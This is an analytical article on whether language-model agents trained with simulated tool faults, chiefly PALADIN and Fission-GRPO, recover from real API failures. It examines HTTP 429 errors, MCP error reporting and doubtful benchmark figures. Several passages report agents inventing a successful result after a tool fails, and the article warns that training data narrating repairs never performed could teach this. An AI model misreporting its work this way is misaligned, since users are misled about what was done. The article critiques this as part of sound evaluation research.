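# Does recovery from simulated API faults carry over to real tool failures?

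## What happens when an agent's tool fails, and which failures count as unfamiliar?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses each step of a task. It interacts with the outside world through tools, which are ordinary software such as a search engine, a company database or an airline's booking system. Tools can fail because a server goes down, a password expires or a supplier renames a field without warning. Researchers now break tools on purpose during training, which is called fault injection, so that agents can practice recovering. Some report that the skill extends to failures their agents never met in training. Most of that evidence comes from small and mid-sized open models working in simulators, where a program or another language model stands in for the real tool. Whether agents recover as well when a real service fails is a separate question.

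### A flight search that fails

Suppose a user asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Lisbon to Oslo next Friday. The model starts with text containing the user's request and a list of tools, including each tool's name, description and accepted arguments. It writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool `search_flights` and fills in the two cities and the date. The surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the text. The model reads the updated text and writes either another call or a final answer. This cycle is the agent loop, and a long task may repeat it dozens of times.

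This time no flights come back. The airline's server returns HTTP 429, "Too Many Requests".

Web servers communicate over HTTP, a protocol in which every final reply carries a three-digit status code whose first digit gives the broad outcome. In IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Status Code Registry*, codes in the 200s mean that the action succeeded, codes in the 400s mean that the problem is on the client's side, and codes in the 500s mean that the server failed to fulfil an apparently valid request. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines 429 for a client that has sent too many requests in a given time. The server may, but need not, add a Retry-After header with the number of seconds to wait. The standard also lets each server choose how to count requests, for example per resource or across a set of machines. So an agent that receives only a 429 does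 not know how long to wait, or whether a different search on the same site would run into the same limit.

It has four basic moves:

- **Retry.** Send the same call again, preferably after a pause.
- **Repair the request.** Change the arguments and call again. This is little use here, since nothing is wrong with the cities or the date, but it is the obvious move when a server rejects a date.
- **Switch tool.** Try another flight-search service.
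- **Stop and report.** Tell the user that the search is unavailable and what remains undone.

*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) trains agents on nearly the same list of responses, which are to retry, reformat, switch tools or terminate. The agent can also do what no designer wants and make up a plausible fare, then carry on as if the search had worked.

An agent can't tell from the status code alone how it should respond. Gupta's *ReliabilityBench*, a benchmark with simulated travel-booking tools, distinguishes a soft rate limit, which a retry can get past, from a hard one, where the provider has suspended the account and retrying won't help. Under the general HTTP standard, a server should explain the problem and state whether it is temporary or permanent, but isn't required to (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022, *4xx Client Error*).

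### What reaches the model

Another layer of software usually sits between the airline's server and the model. Increasingly, that layer follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools that run on separate servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits above 400 million, a fourfold rise within the year.

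Under the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), client software inside the agent requests a server's list of tools, passes on the model's calls, and receives results or errors. A tool execution error is an ordinary result with the flag `isError` set to true and text that explains the problem; clients should pass it to the model. A protocol error reports a problem such as a malformed request or the name of a tool that does not exist, and clients may pass it to the model. According to Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide to the official TypeScript kit, the model never sees protocol errors, and the message text is the only information it gets about a tool error.

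How an error is reported can decide whether the model can recover from it. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, an accepted proposal to change the standard, describes a flight-booking tool that rejects departure dates in the past. If the rejection is sent as a protocol error, the model doesn't learn the reason for it. The proposal's example is the coding assistant Cursor, which typically sent dates in 2024 and repeated the same failing request three times. This is an anecdote without counts, but the mechanism is clear. In the current specification's example, the tool returns an error that says the date must be in the future and gives the current date, which is all the model needs to correct the request.

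How much the agent learns about the 429 depends largely on the code between the airline and the agent. That code may pass on the status code and the waiting time, or it may return only "Search failed". If it is carelessly written, it may catch the exception and return an empty list of flights, which looks identical to a correct result when no flights exist.

### Faults, failures and how long they last

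*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, and a fault as the known or supposed cause. (Between the two is an "error", which means a bad internal state, not an error message.) *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to tool calls. The failure is what the agent's software encounters when it calls the tool, such as an error message instead of a result, a long delay or a malformed value. The fault is the bug, misconfiguration or outage that caused it.

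In the flight search, the failure is the 429. The fault could be a loop in the agent's own code that sent forty searches in a minute, a colleague's program that shares the same account, or a limit that the airline set too low. One fault can also produce different failures. Nottingham and Fielding note that an overloaded server may drop connections instead of sending a 429, so the same excess of requests can produce no status code.

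Failures also differ in whether the tool reports them. An explicit failure comes with an error message or error status code. A silent failure looks like a normal result, such as last month's fares returned with a status code of 200. Avižienis and colleagues call these "signaled" and "unsignaled" failures and reserve "silent failure" for a service that delivers nothing at all, so the term may mean something different in older papers. In the experiments in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents noticed that something was wrong 91.3% of the time when the tool returned an error message, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a wrong value in the right format.

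Failures also differ in persistence, and Iannillo and colleagues distinguish three patterns. A permanent failure, such as a suspended account, recurs on every call until someone outside fixes the cause. A transient failure, such as a limit that resets after a minute, is short-lived and clears without help. An intermittent failure, such as a limit that trips whenever other customers are busy, alternates between faulty and correct behaviour in bursts, so a single success does not show that the trouble is over.

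All of these can produce the same 429 error. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents with unreliable tools, describes such an environment as partially observable because the agent cannot directly determine whether an exception reflects a transient failure. The agent has to guess, and a good guess depends on how common each kind of failure is.

Some invented numbers show how much. Say that 80% of an agent's 429s are transient and the rest permanent, and that a transient one clears by the next attempt with probability 0.7. After one failed retry, the chance that the failure is transient has dropped to

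$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2} \approx 0.55,$$

and a second retry is still a reasonable bet. Now let only 10% be transient. After one failed retry the chance is about 3%, and the agent should already have moved on to another tool or to the user. The message is the same in both worlds, word for word, but the right response to it is not.

### Why one odd response changes everything after it

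Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the agent as a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action in view of everything so far:

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t), \qquad h_t = (q, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}).$$

Here $q$ is the user's request, each $a$ is an action such as a tool call, each $o$ is the resulting observation, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. Each step adds one action and one observation to the history, so $h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_t)$.

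In the flight search, the 429 error is $o_1$. It enters $h_2$ and stays in every later history, because each history contains the one before it. Even if the second search works, the model makes all its later choices from different text than it would have had in a clean run. A silent failure also affects later steps through the history. If the first search returns last month's fare of €60, the agent may pick that flight, check it against the user's budget and quote a total, and each step will follow sensibly from the text before it.

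An odd tool response can ruin a task even if it makes the agent only slightly less accurate at each later step. An agent that takes the right action 98% of the time gets through ten steps without a mistake in about 82% of runs ($0.98^{10}$). If an odd response after the second step lowers its accuracy to 90% on the remaining eight, that figure falls to about 41%. This rough calculation treats the steps as independent and assumes mistakes can't be corrected later, so it overstates the failure rate for an agent that can correct itself.

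A model's ability to handle an unfamiliar history depends largely on the histories it was trained on. Two training methods affect this ability, and researchers often use one after the other.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example transcripts. It adjusts the weights to make each recorded action $a_t$ more probable given the recorded history $h_t$, raising the sum of $\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ over the examples. If the tools work in every transcript, the model gets no demonstration of what to do after a 429 error. If some transcripts show a pause and a retry after a 429, the model learns to do the same, whether or not a retry would be wise in a different setting.

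In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task. A scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the actions in high-reward attempts more probable. The model therefore trains on the consequences of its own choices, including bad ones, but it encounters only the failures that its training environment produces. If the scoring rule rewards only correct final answers, the model gets no credit for honestly reporting that the search tool is down.

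### Three meanings of "unseen"

Both methods leave open the same question about failures that were not in training. Machine-learning researchers call a test case out of distribution when it differs from the training examples, but the term means little unless they say how it differs. Papers on tool recovery use "unseen" and "novel" to mean at least three different things.

One kind of unfamiliar failure is **a new tool with a familiar fault**. For example, an agent practises on 429 errors from a flight search and then meets a 429 from a hotel search. The tool's name, arguments and documentation are new, but the failure and the sensible response are the same. Success shows that the agent's recovery isn't tied to one tool's name. This test doesn't require a real tool. Gupta describes an earlier benchmark, ToolAlpaca, as testing generalisation to unseen tools through simulated responses.

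A failure can also be unfamiliar because it is **a new kind of fault inside the same simulator**. For example, researchers train an agent on timeouts and rate limits, then test it on renamed fields, which it never saw in training. This is a harder test, because the agent has to work out a response instead of recalling one. But the same people, or the same language model, usually wrote both the training faults and the test faults. The two sets can therefore share features unrelated to the type of fault, such as the length and tone of the messages, the number of retries before a tool recovers, or the presence of a spare tool that works. Tian and colleagues also guarantee at least one valid route to the answer in every task they disrupt. This is sensible for a benchmark, because a failure can then be blamed on the agent rather than the task, but when a real tool such as an airline's server fails,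 there may be no valid route.

The remaining meaning of "unfamiliar failure" is **a failure that a live service produces**, which nobody designed for the agent. Its error text may be an HTML page meant for a human reader, and the wait may last an hour. A booking may also have gone through before the connection dropped, so a retry buys a second ticket.

The literature does not keep these distinct. The abstract of *PALADIN*, for instance, puts "novel failures" and "unseen tool APIs" in one sentence as if the second were evidence for the first. Vuddanti and colleagues also ran their tests in a simulator built on GPT-5.

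Success with new tools or new simulated faults does not establish that an agent can recover from live failures. Tian and colleagues write $V^\pi_P$ for how well a policy $\pi$ performs in environment $P$. They measure fragility as the loss $V^\pi_{P_0} - V^\pi_{P_h}$, where $P_0$ is an environment in which tools behave as documented and $P_h$ is one with injected hazards. The benchmark's builders made both environments. Someone about to deploy the agent needs to know $V^\pi_{P_{\text{live}}}$, its performance in the live environment. They cannot infer this from any amount of data on the other two without some reason to think that $P_h$ resembles $P_{\text{live}}$.

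Simulated tests are still useful. An agent that fails when a simulated hotel search replaces a simulated flight search will probably do badly on the open internet, and a simulator allows comparisons that live services do not. Lv and colleagues chose a sandbox to keep the uncontrollable transient noise of real APIs out of their measurements, but a deployed agent has to handle that noise too.

An agent that can handle new tools and new faults may still mishandle a live failure, because live failures can differ from simulated ones in other ways. In the two worlds of 429s, the tool and the message were both familiar, and only the share of failures that clear by themselves changed. An agent with a well-learned habit of retrying would then have been wrong most of the time.

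## What did training on an error catalogue achieve?

One way to prepare an agent for a 429 error is to train it on transcripts in which another agent handles one well. Ordinary tool-use training data contains few of these, because developers mostly keep runs that went smoothly. Vuddanti and colleagues tried to supply more with PALADIN, a method for producing such transcripts and training models on them, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They conclude that models can learn to recover from errors by example, and that this skill carries over to errors and tools the examples left out. They have good evidence that models can learn to recover, but much weaker evidence that the skill carries over, and the figure most often cited for the carry-over, 95.2%, probably doesn't measure what they say it measures in the abstract.

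### How the training transcripts come about

The tasks come from ToolBench, a public dataset of user requests and tool descriptions for more than 16,000 web APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another). In a typical request, a user asks for a brand's Instagram profile and recent posts.

Vuddanti and colleagues add an error catalogue to these tasks, which they call a recovery dictionary. It lists more than 55 failures, each with a sample output and a recommended response. The recommended response to a 429 is to obey the Retry-After header or to wait longer after each failed attempt. If the output is garbled, the agent should retry once and then switch to a more tolerant parser or another tool. If a value has the wrong type, the agent should report a data-quality problem, convert the value if the rules allow it, and otherwise discard it. Vuddanti and colleagues compiled the entries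 from developer forums, documentation and earlier research, and sorted them under the seven classes of ToolScan, a published classification of the errors that language models make with tools. The entries fit these classes only loosely, because several classes describe the agent's own mistakes, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, whereas an agent can get a 429 even when it has done everything right.

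The flight search serves to illustrate how a transcript comes about:

1. A control program takes the task and its tools, and specifies an error, the form it takes and the turn at which it appears. Here that is a 429 on the first call to `search_flights`.
2. The program cuts the transcript off at the failure.
3. It hands GPT-5 the request, the tool descriptions, the conversation so far, the error and the catalogue. GPT-5 writes the rest, including the agent's reasoning, its next calls and the tools' replies. Each corrective step begins with the tag "Recovery:", and the transcript ends either with an answer for the user or with an explanation of why there isn't one.
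4. The program stores the finished transcript with labels for the error and the recovery.

The same task can yield several transcripts, such as one with a timeout and one with garbled data. Of the roughly 50,000 transcripts in the full set, about 80% contain a failure. The other 20%, in which everything works, are included so that the model doesn't lose its ordinary competence with tools.

The recoveries GPT-5 wrote seem to matter a good deal. When Vuddanti and colleagues trained agents on injected failures without them, the agents came to retry just once and missed when they should have changed the plan or switched tools. The paper gives no figures for this result, so the size of the effect is unknown.

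### The catalogue reaches the agent twice

The training is supervised fine-tuning, with extra weight on the corrective steps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PALADIN}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the usual fine-tuning penalty, computed over every token (a word or a piece of one) that the model should imitate. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the same penalty, computed only over the text that follows a "Recovery:" tag. If both terms cover the same transcript, recovery tokens carry weight $1+\lambda$ and all other tokens carry weight 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, for instance, the penalty for failing to predict a recovery token would be 1.5 times the penalty for failing to predict any other token.

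This formula has no term for whether a recovery works. The model learns to write what GPT-5 wrote after an error, so it will do well to the extent that GPT-5 responded sensibly.

Vuddanti and colleagues trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts a small set of added ones. They went through the data once, eight transcripts at a time, for roughly 6,250 updates. This is little training by the usual standards, which makes the size of the gains more striking.

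The catalogue then comes in a second time, while the agent is working. When a tool fails, PALADIN compares the observed error $f_{\text{obs}}$ with each failure $f_i$ in the catalogue $E$ and picks the closest:

$$f_{\text{ref}} = \arg\min_{f_i \in E} d(f_{\text{obs}}, f_i)$$

Here $d$ measures how far apart two error signatures are. The agent then carries out the response stored with the closest entry. The look-up always returns an entry, even for an error that resembles nothing in the catalogue, so it cannot identify unfamiliar errors alone. It also compares errors and not their causes, so a transient 429 and a permanent one can get the same response.

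### Four scores and four models

Vuddanti and colleagues use four metrics:

- Recovery rate is the number of failures recovered divided by the number encountered.
- Task success rate is the number of tasks completed divided by the number attempted.
- Catastrophic success rate is one minus the share of failures after which the agent invented a success. In spite of the name, a high score is good.
- Efficiency score is one divided by the average number of steps per task.

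The main test, PaladinEval, uses requests from ToolBench's evaluation set and injects one labelled failure into each episode at a chosen turn, with the failures spread evenly over the seven ToolScan classes. It also includes clean episodes, which don't count as recoveries. The table compares each model before and after the full treatment of training plus look-up. The step counts are the reciprocals of the efficiency scores.

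| Model | Recovery rate | Task success rate | Catastrophic success rate | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% → 79.8% | 17.5% → 78.7% | 17.6% → 80.7% | 2.3 → 3.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% → 89.7% | 23.6% → 78.4% | 29.0% → 82.6% | 2.1 → 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7% → 94.7% | 37.5% → 79.5% | 56.5% → 94.6% | 3.2 → 2.8 |
| AM-Thinking-V1 | 49.9% → 96.1% | 52.9% → 81.2% | 60.2% → 88.7% | 2.4 → 2.6 |

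Of these large changes, the most important for a user may be the drop in false reports of success. After a failure, the untrained Llama model falsely reported success 82.4% of the time. The PALADIN version did so 19.3% of the time, which is still about one failure in five.

An agent can recover from a failure without finishing the task. In the Qwen row, the recovery rate is 94.7% and the task completion rate is 79.5%. Part of the gap may come from what counts as a recovery. In the training transcripts, an agent that hits repeated permission errors correctly stops and explains why, and a grader could reasonably count that as a recovery even though the user gets no flights.

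The episodes are also short, averaging about three steps. A failed call, a second attempt and a final answer already make three, if each counts as one. So the scores mostly reflect what an agent does right after an error. They provide little evidence about whether an odd response early in a long task causes problems at the twentieth step.

Some of PALADIN's figures are inconsistent. For Gemma, the main table gives a task success rate of 78.38%, but the text and charts give 87.38%. Gemma's recovery rate appears as 89.68%, 89.80% and 89.86% in different places, and *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* repeats the last figure in its summary of PALADIN. The abstract calls the rise from 23.75% to 89.86% a 66% relative improvement, but it is a rise of 66 percentage points, which nearly quadruples the rate. The appendix lists a 27-billion-parameter Gemma among the trained models, but the results are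 for a 12-billion-parameter one. On the project page, Vuddanti and colleagues report a task success rate of 0.91, which is higher than any in the paper, and an efficiency score of 0.94, which would mean barely more than one step per task. These discrepancies don't threaten the broad finding, because the gains of 46 to 66 points are much larger, but claims that depend on a few points or a decimal place are worth checking.

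### The case that recovery is a learnable skill

Practice with working tools generally did less to improve recovery than training on the error catalogue. Vuddanti and colleagues also tested agents trained on ToolBench's successful transcripts. That training raised Qwen's task success rate from 37.5% to 60.4% but lowered its recovery rate from 37.7% to 33.5%. Gemma's recovery rate rose by nine points and AM-Thinking's by less than two. Llama was the exception, with a gain of 27 points, though PALADIN then added another 31.

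A larger model does not automatically recover better. AM-Thinking, the largest of the four at 32 billion parameters, recovered from half of its failures without training. The 8-billion-parameter Llama easily exceeded that rate after training. The four models come from different developers, and all of them improved with training.

The gains also persisted on a second set of requests, which Vuddanti and colleagues took from ToolReflection, an earlier project on correcting faulty tool calls. PALADIN's recovery rates there were 73.3% to 92.9%, two to six percentage points below its rates on PaladinEval. These requests did not come from ToolBench, so the agents had not simply memorised how to recover from faults in one style of task, but both tests used the same simulator.

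These results strongly suggest that the model learned something general from the training. Vuddanti and colleagues go further and describe recovery as a learned policy. On this view, the agent picks up patterns such as "retry, then switch tools, then stop and explain". Because such patterns aren't tied to a particular API or error code, they should also work on new ones. The hypothesis is sensible, since people who have learned to deal with one unreliable supplier usually deal better with the next.

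The test of it is how much the agent can do without the catalogue at its elbow. Vuddanti and colleagues ran PALADIN with the look-up switched off:

| Model | Untrained | Trained, no look-up | Trained, with look-up | CRITIC-style agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 48.6% | 79.8% | 63.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% | 76.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% | 81.7% |
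| AM-Thinking-V1 | 49.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% | 89.9% |

Training alone added 27 to 38 points to the recovery rate, which is the paper's best evidence that the models themselves learned to recover from errors. Letting the agent look up errors in the catalogue added another 15 to 31 points, with the largest gain for Llama, the smallest model. Llama improved from 21.8% to 79.8% overall, but loses more than half of that gain when the agent can't consult the catalogue.

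The last column gives less support to the idea of a learned skill. It shows the results of a rival system that Vuddanti and colleagues built in the style of CRITIC, a method that puts a model's output through a round of criticism and repair. Here a second model, Gemma-12B, inspects every tool result. When it flags an error, the agent gets access to a stored set of recovery actions with probability 0.7. Going by the description, the agent itself had no recovery training, yet it beat the trained agent without look-up on all four models, by 8 to 15 points. Good advice at the moment of failure seems to have helped more than prior training on tens of thousands of examples.

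When a failure isn't in the catalogue, an agent that relies on looking up advice would apply the remedy for the closest entry, which helps only if the two problems are similar enough. An agent with the recovery skill in its weights could improvise instead.

A fairer comparison would give an untrained model PALADIN's look-up all the time and measure what training adds. Vuddanti and colleagues chose 0.7 to approximate CRITIC's partial access to outside information, and the rival's score, and therefore PALADIN's lead, presumably depends on that choice.

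It is also somewhat unclear which errors the agent faced in the run without look-up. The caption of the relevant charts mentions unseen error types, but the recovery rates shown for the agent with look-up are those from the ordinary test. If the agent met unfamiliar errors only when look-up was off, those errors account for some of the drop in recovery. The text describes the comparison as removing only the look-up, which is the more natural reading.

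A year later, two of the same researchers published *Recoverability Has a Law* (Vuddanti and Chittiprolu, 2026), which mainly proposes a formula linking an agent's losses after failures to its success and its costs. To test the formula, they built FORTIFY, which, like PALADIN, combines training on synthetic failures with retrieval of similar cases. Removing retrieval cut FORTIFY's recovery rate from 94.7% to 84.5%, compared with 38.2% for an untrained model, so retrieval mattered less than it did in PALADIN. The figures aren't exactly comparable with PALADIN's, because the later paper defines recovery rate as the chance that a whole run succeeds. But they make it more plausible that training can produce most of the improvement in recovery, at least in a model of 14 billion parameters.

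### What the 95.2% probably measures

According to the abstract, PALADIN retains "95.2% recovery performance on unseen tool APIs". A reader would take this to mean that Vuddanti and colleagues trained the agent on some tools, tested it on others, and found that it lost about a twentieth of its recovery rate.

In an appendix, Vuddanti and colleagues do describe a test of that sort, run on APIs held out of training but with the same simulator and error taxonomy. They give no figures, but they say that the agents kept a large fraction of their recovery performance and handled mismatched and malformed data well on the new tools. Most of the remaining errors, they say, involved authentication and pagination (fetching a long list one page at a time). This is believable and has some limited use. Malformed data is recognizable in any tool, but each service has its own way of logging in and of splitting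 up results, which an agent can't guess from general experience.

The numbers in the paper that do yield 95.2% come from a different experiment. For what they call the generalisation set, Vuddanti and colleagues took ToolBench requests they had not used before and injected errors that were absent from the catalogue. A set of charts in the appendix gives the recovery rates for familiar errors and for these unseen types:

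| Model | Familiar errors | Unseen error types | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.77% | 71.57% | 89.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 89.80% | 87.35% | 97.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 94.67% | 91.37% | 96.5% |
| AM-Thinking-V1 | 96.08% | 93.42% | 97.2% |

The mean of the last column is

$$\frac{0.897 + 0.973 + 0.965 + 0.972}{4} \approx 0.952.$$

This is a reconstruction, because Vuddanti and colleagues do not show their calculation. It matches their figure to the last digit, which makes it likely but not certain. The same calculation for the catastrophic success rate gives 95.0%, so figures near 95% are easy to get. The held-out-API run also appears to be a separate experiment. They say the catastrophic success rate fell less than the other two scores in that run, but the charts show this only for Llama. The headline figure could therefore have come from unpublished results for new APIs,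 but then two unrelated experiments would have produced the same 95.2%. The simpler explanation is that the abstract mislabels a result about new errors.

If the reconstruction is right, the mistake makes the finding look weaker than it is in one respect. New types of error are a harder test than familiar errors in new tools, and losing only 2.5 to 8.2 points on them is a respectable result. But the claim about new tools would then have no figures to support it.

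The average also doesn't show that Llama did worst. On unseen errors, Llama kept 89.7% of its recovery rate, and its task success rate fell from 78.7% to 67.4%. According to the main text, PALADIN scored above 79% for recovery, 78% for task success and 80% for catastrophic success on unseen errors, but those are the scores for familiar errors. In the charts, Llama is below all three figures for unseen errors, and Gemma is below the one for catastrophic success.

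When a model's initial recovery rate is high, the percentage retained makes the decline look small. AM-Thinking kept 97.2% of its recovery rate, but the share of failures it did not recover from rose from 3.9% to 6.6%, an increase of about two thirds. That share rose by 62% for Qwen, 41% for Llama and 24% for Gemma. These increases will matter more than the percentage retained to anyone who has to clean up after an agent.

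It is harder to tell how new the unseen errors were. None was among the 55 in the catalogue, but some may have closely resembled a listed error. A "service temporarily overloaded" message, for example, calls for the same response as a 429. The look-up was presumably also running during the test. On the project page, Vuddanti and colleagues describe a script that maps unseen failures to known recovery examples. The small drop could therefore mean that the model had learned to reason about unfamiliar errors, or that the closest catalogue entry was usually similar enough. Testing the model on the unseen errors with the look-up off, and comparing it with an untrained model on the same errors, would separate these explanations. The charts include neither the untrained model nor a measure of how similar each new error is to its closest match.

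### GPT-5 as teacher, tool and examiner

GPT-5 wrote the recoveries that the agents imitated, simulated the tools during the tests, and graded the transcripts. A GPT model also chose which error to pair with each PaladinEval request. The PALADIN agents never called a live service.

With GPT-5 in all these roles, an agent may score well partly because it has learned to recover from errors the way GPT-5 does. The grader uses guidelines that list the expected recovery strategies, and the training transcripts are full of strategies that GPT-5 wrote from the same catalogue. If GPT-5 is wrong about how to respond to an error, the mistake enters both the training data and the grades, and the scores would not reveal it.

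On the project page, Vuddanti and colleagues describe the grader as deterministic, with its random variation turned off and a fixed seed. This helps others reproduce a score, but it doesn't make the score correct.

Vuddanti and colleagues fix the simulated tools' replies to recovery actions in advance to reduce variation between runs, so the script determines whether a retry succeeds. This is a fair way to compare methods, since every agent faces the same script. But in the two worlds of 429s described earlier, the right response depended on how often such errors clear by themselves. An agent can't learn how often real errors clear, or show that it has learned this, when the script sets that frequency.

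These objections cast much more doubt on the exact scores than on the large differences. An examiner's taste could well shift scores by a few points, which might explain some of PALADIN's average lead of 12 points in recovery rate over the CRITIC-style agent across both sets of requests. It is very unlikely to explain why the untrained Llama model invented a success after four in five failures. Inventing a result is easy to spot and wrong by any standard, and the trained model did it much less.

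In the later paper, Vuddanti and Chittiprolu also tested their recovery methods outside the simulator, on three live services for weather, travel search and financial data, with 50 to 100 runs on each and no retuning. The more efficient methods again suffered smaller losses after failures. The losses were slightly larger than the formula predicted, which they attribute to more variable behaviour and changing data formats. They present the test as an illustration and publish no recovery rates for it, so the 94.7% from their benchmarks can't be compared with a live figure.

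## Is the training data authentic, or an artefact of the simulator?

PALADIN's scores are informative about live failures only to the extent that its training data resembles them. Vuddanti and colleagues write that the data reflects authentic recovery behaviour, "not synthetic artifacts", because the error catalogue draws on real sources such as the developer forum Stack Overflow, LangChain's documentation and company engineering blogs.

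The training data is partly authentic. A transcript about a 429 error contains a kind of fault, the wording of the error message, when it arrives, the agent's action, and the tool's reply to that action. Real sources support the kinds of fault and, in part, the actions. GPT-5 or a control program supplied the rest.

### Real faults in invented messages

The paper prints eleven of the 55 or more catalogue entries, including expired keys, missing pages, overloaded servers, timeouts and truncated data. Anyone who has written software that calls a web service will recognise all eleven. This part of the claim holds up well, with two reservations.

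Vuddanti and colleagues describe the catalogue as rooted in "actual agent failure logs", but they list no collection of logs among their sources, and they propose error logs from production systems as future work in their conclusion. Forum posts are a skewed substitute, since people tend to post about errors that puzzle them.

They also assume that each tool's documentation is accurate. They cite ToolFuzz, a program that looks for mismatches between tools and their documentation, which found many across 67 tools. They treat these mismatches as a problem to fix before the agent starts work, but a deployed agent will encounter tools that nobody has fixed.

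The wording of the errors is much less realistic. The paper's table labels its sample messages "Simulated Output", and the seven entries for HTTP errors all have the same two fields, a short English phrase and a status number. The entry for a 429 has only "Rate limit exceeded" and the number, with no Retry-After header specifying how long to wait. An agent that sees it can therefore practise only the fallback of waiting longer after each attempt, unless GPT-5 makes up a waiting time while writing the transcript. The entry for an overloaded server also lacks this header. The samples for timeouts and failed address look-ups are more realistic because they use the names of exceptions from a common Python library.

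In the one training transcript in the paper, the agent looks up Nike's Instagram profile and gets a result whose error field is empty, yet its next step is tagged "Recovery:". The printed version is abridged, so the failure may be in a part that Vuddanti and colleagues left out. The tool then returns a post with the identifier 1234567890, which looks like a placeholder.

The timing and frequency of the errors don't come from any real source. The test, for instance, is spread evenly over seven error classes, regardless of how common each one is in practice. In one printed example, the user asks for popular AliExpress products and a check on some email domains, and the GPT model that picks the errors chose an outage at one of the two services. The justification given is that this would be "a realistic failure". That is sensible, but the judgement of what is realistic comes from a language model.

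### Advice for developers, acted out by an agent

The recovery actions have better support. Waiting longer between retries is standard engineering practice, and Vuddanti and colleagues cite Amazon's guidance on it. But advice on developer forums is meant for developers, who can do things that an agent usually can't. The actions in the published part of the recovery dictionary include checking server logs, contacting support, synchronising the system clock and regenerating credentials, none of which an agent can do if its only tool is `search_flights`.

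The dictionary and the printed catalogue also differ on how an agent should handle an invalid API key. In the catalogue, it should stop and report the problem, because retrying is futile. In the dictionary, it should refresh its tokens and, if the error persists, obtain new credentials. Either could be right, depending on what the user has authorised, but a model can't learn that distinction from an error code.

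The weakest layer is the environment's reply. The dictionary pairs each recovery step with a message in the role of a tool:

| Error | What the agent proposes | The environment's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 400 or 422, bad request | Check the address, headers and data | "Validated URL and headers; payload verified with no syntax errors." |
| 400 or 422, bad request | Send only the required fields | "Minimal payload testing performed; error persists." |
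| 401 or 403, access refused | Synchronise the clock and regenerate credentials | "System time synchronized; no IP blocks detected." |
| 407, proxy login required | Update the proxy settings | "Proxy credentials updated; connection succeeded." |

No flight-search service returns messages like these. They describe work as if the agent had done it, but in the dictionary the agent only writes a paragraph about what to do and never calls a tool. A model that imitated this pattern would learn that announcing a repair is enough to make it happen, which is close to the false claims of success that PALADIN is supposed to prevent.

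It's unclear how much of the pattern reached the training data. It can't have dominated the data, because the printed transcript contains proper tool calls and the trained agents invented success far less often than the untrained ones. But none of the repairs were checked against a live service, so it's also unclear whether they would have worked.

### Learning from the model's own errors

Even with a perfect copy of a live 429, the training data may not match the failures a deployed agent meets, because the agent causes many of them itself, for example by leaving out a required argument. Different models make different mistakes, so a transcript written in advance may show a model a mistake it might never make. Su, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Failure makes the agent stronger*, train on constructed sequences of an erroneous call, a diagnosis and a corrected call. They report better error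 recovery on an established benchmark, so the approach can work. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, object that such collections become outdated, because a model's typical errors change as it improves.

Their alternative starts from GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model makes a group of attempts at the same request, here eight. Training compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with the group's mean $\mu_R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$:

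$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and attempts with a negative $\hat{A}_i$ less likely. If all eight attempts fail with the same reward, every $\hat{A}_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Even when the rewards differ, a low reward makes the failed call less likely without showing the model what to do after it.

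Fission-GRPO turns the failed attempts into new exercises. Suppose the model searches for flights but puts a city name where an airport code belongs:

1. The training program compares the call with a known correct one. Anything short of a full match counts as an error.
2. It attaches an error message. If the call's format is broken, the message comes from fixed rules. If the content is wrong, a second model, the error simulator, writes one.
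3. The original request, the failed call and the message together become a new starting point. The program stores these and uses the most recent first, so that they reflect the model's current errors.
4. The model makes a fresh group of attempts from that starting point, and GRPO rewards the ones that recover.

Zhang and colleagues built the error simulator by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B, an open model, on about 2,000 failed calls from error logs. The calls are real model output, but the error messages came from Claude Sonnet 4 rather than a server. The simulator is also given the correct call and instructed to write a short, realistic message that helps the agent understand its mistake.

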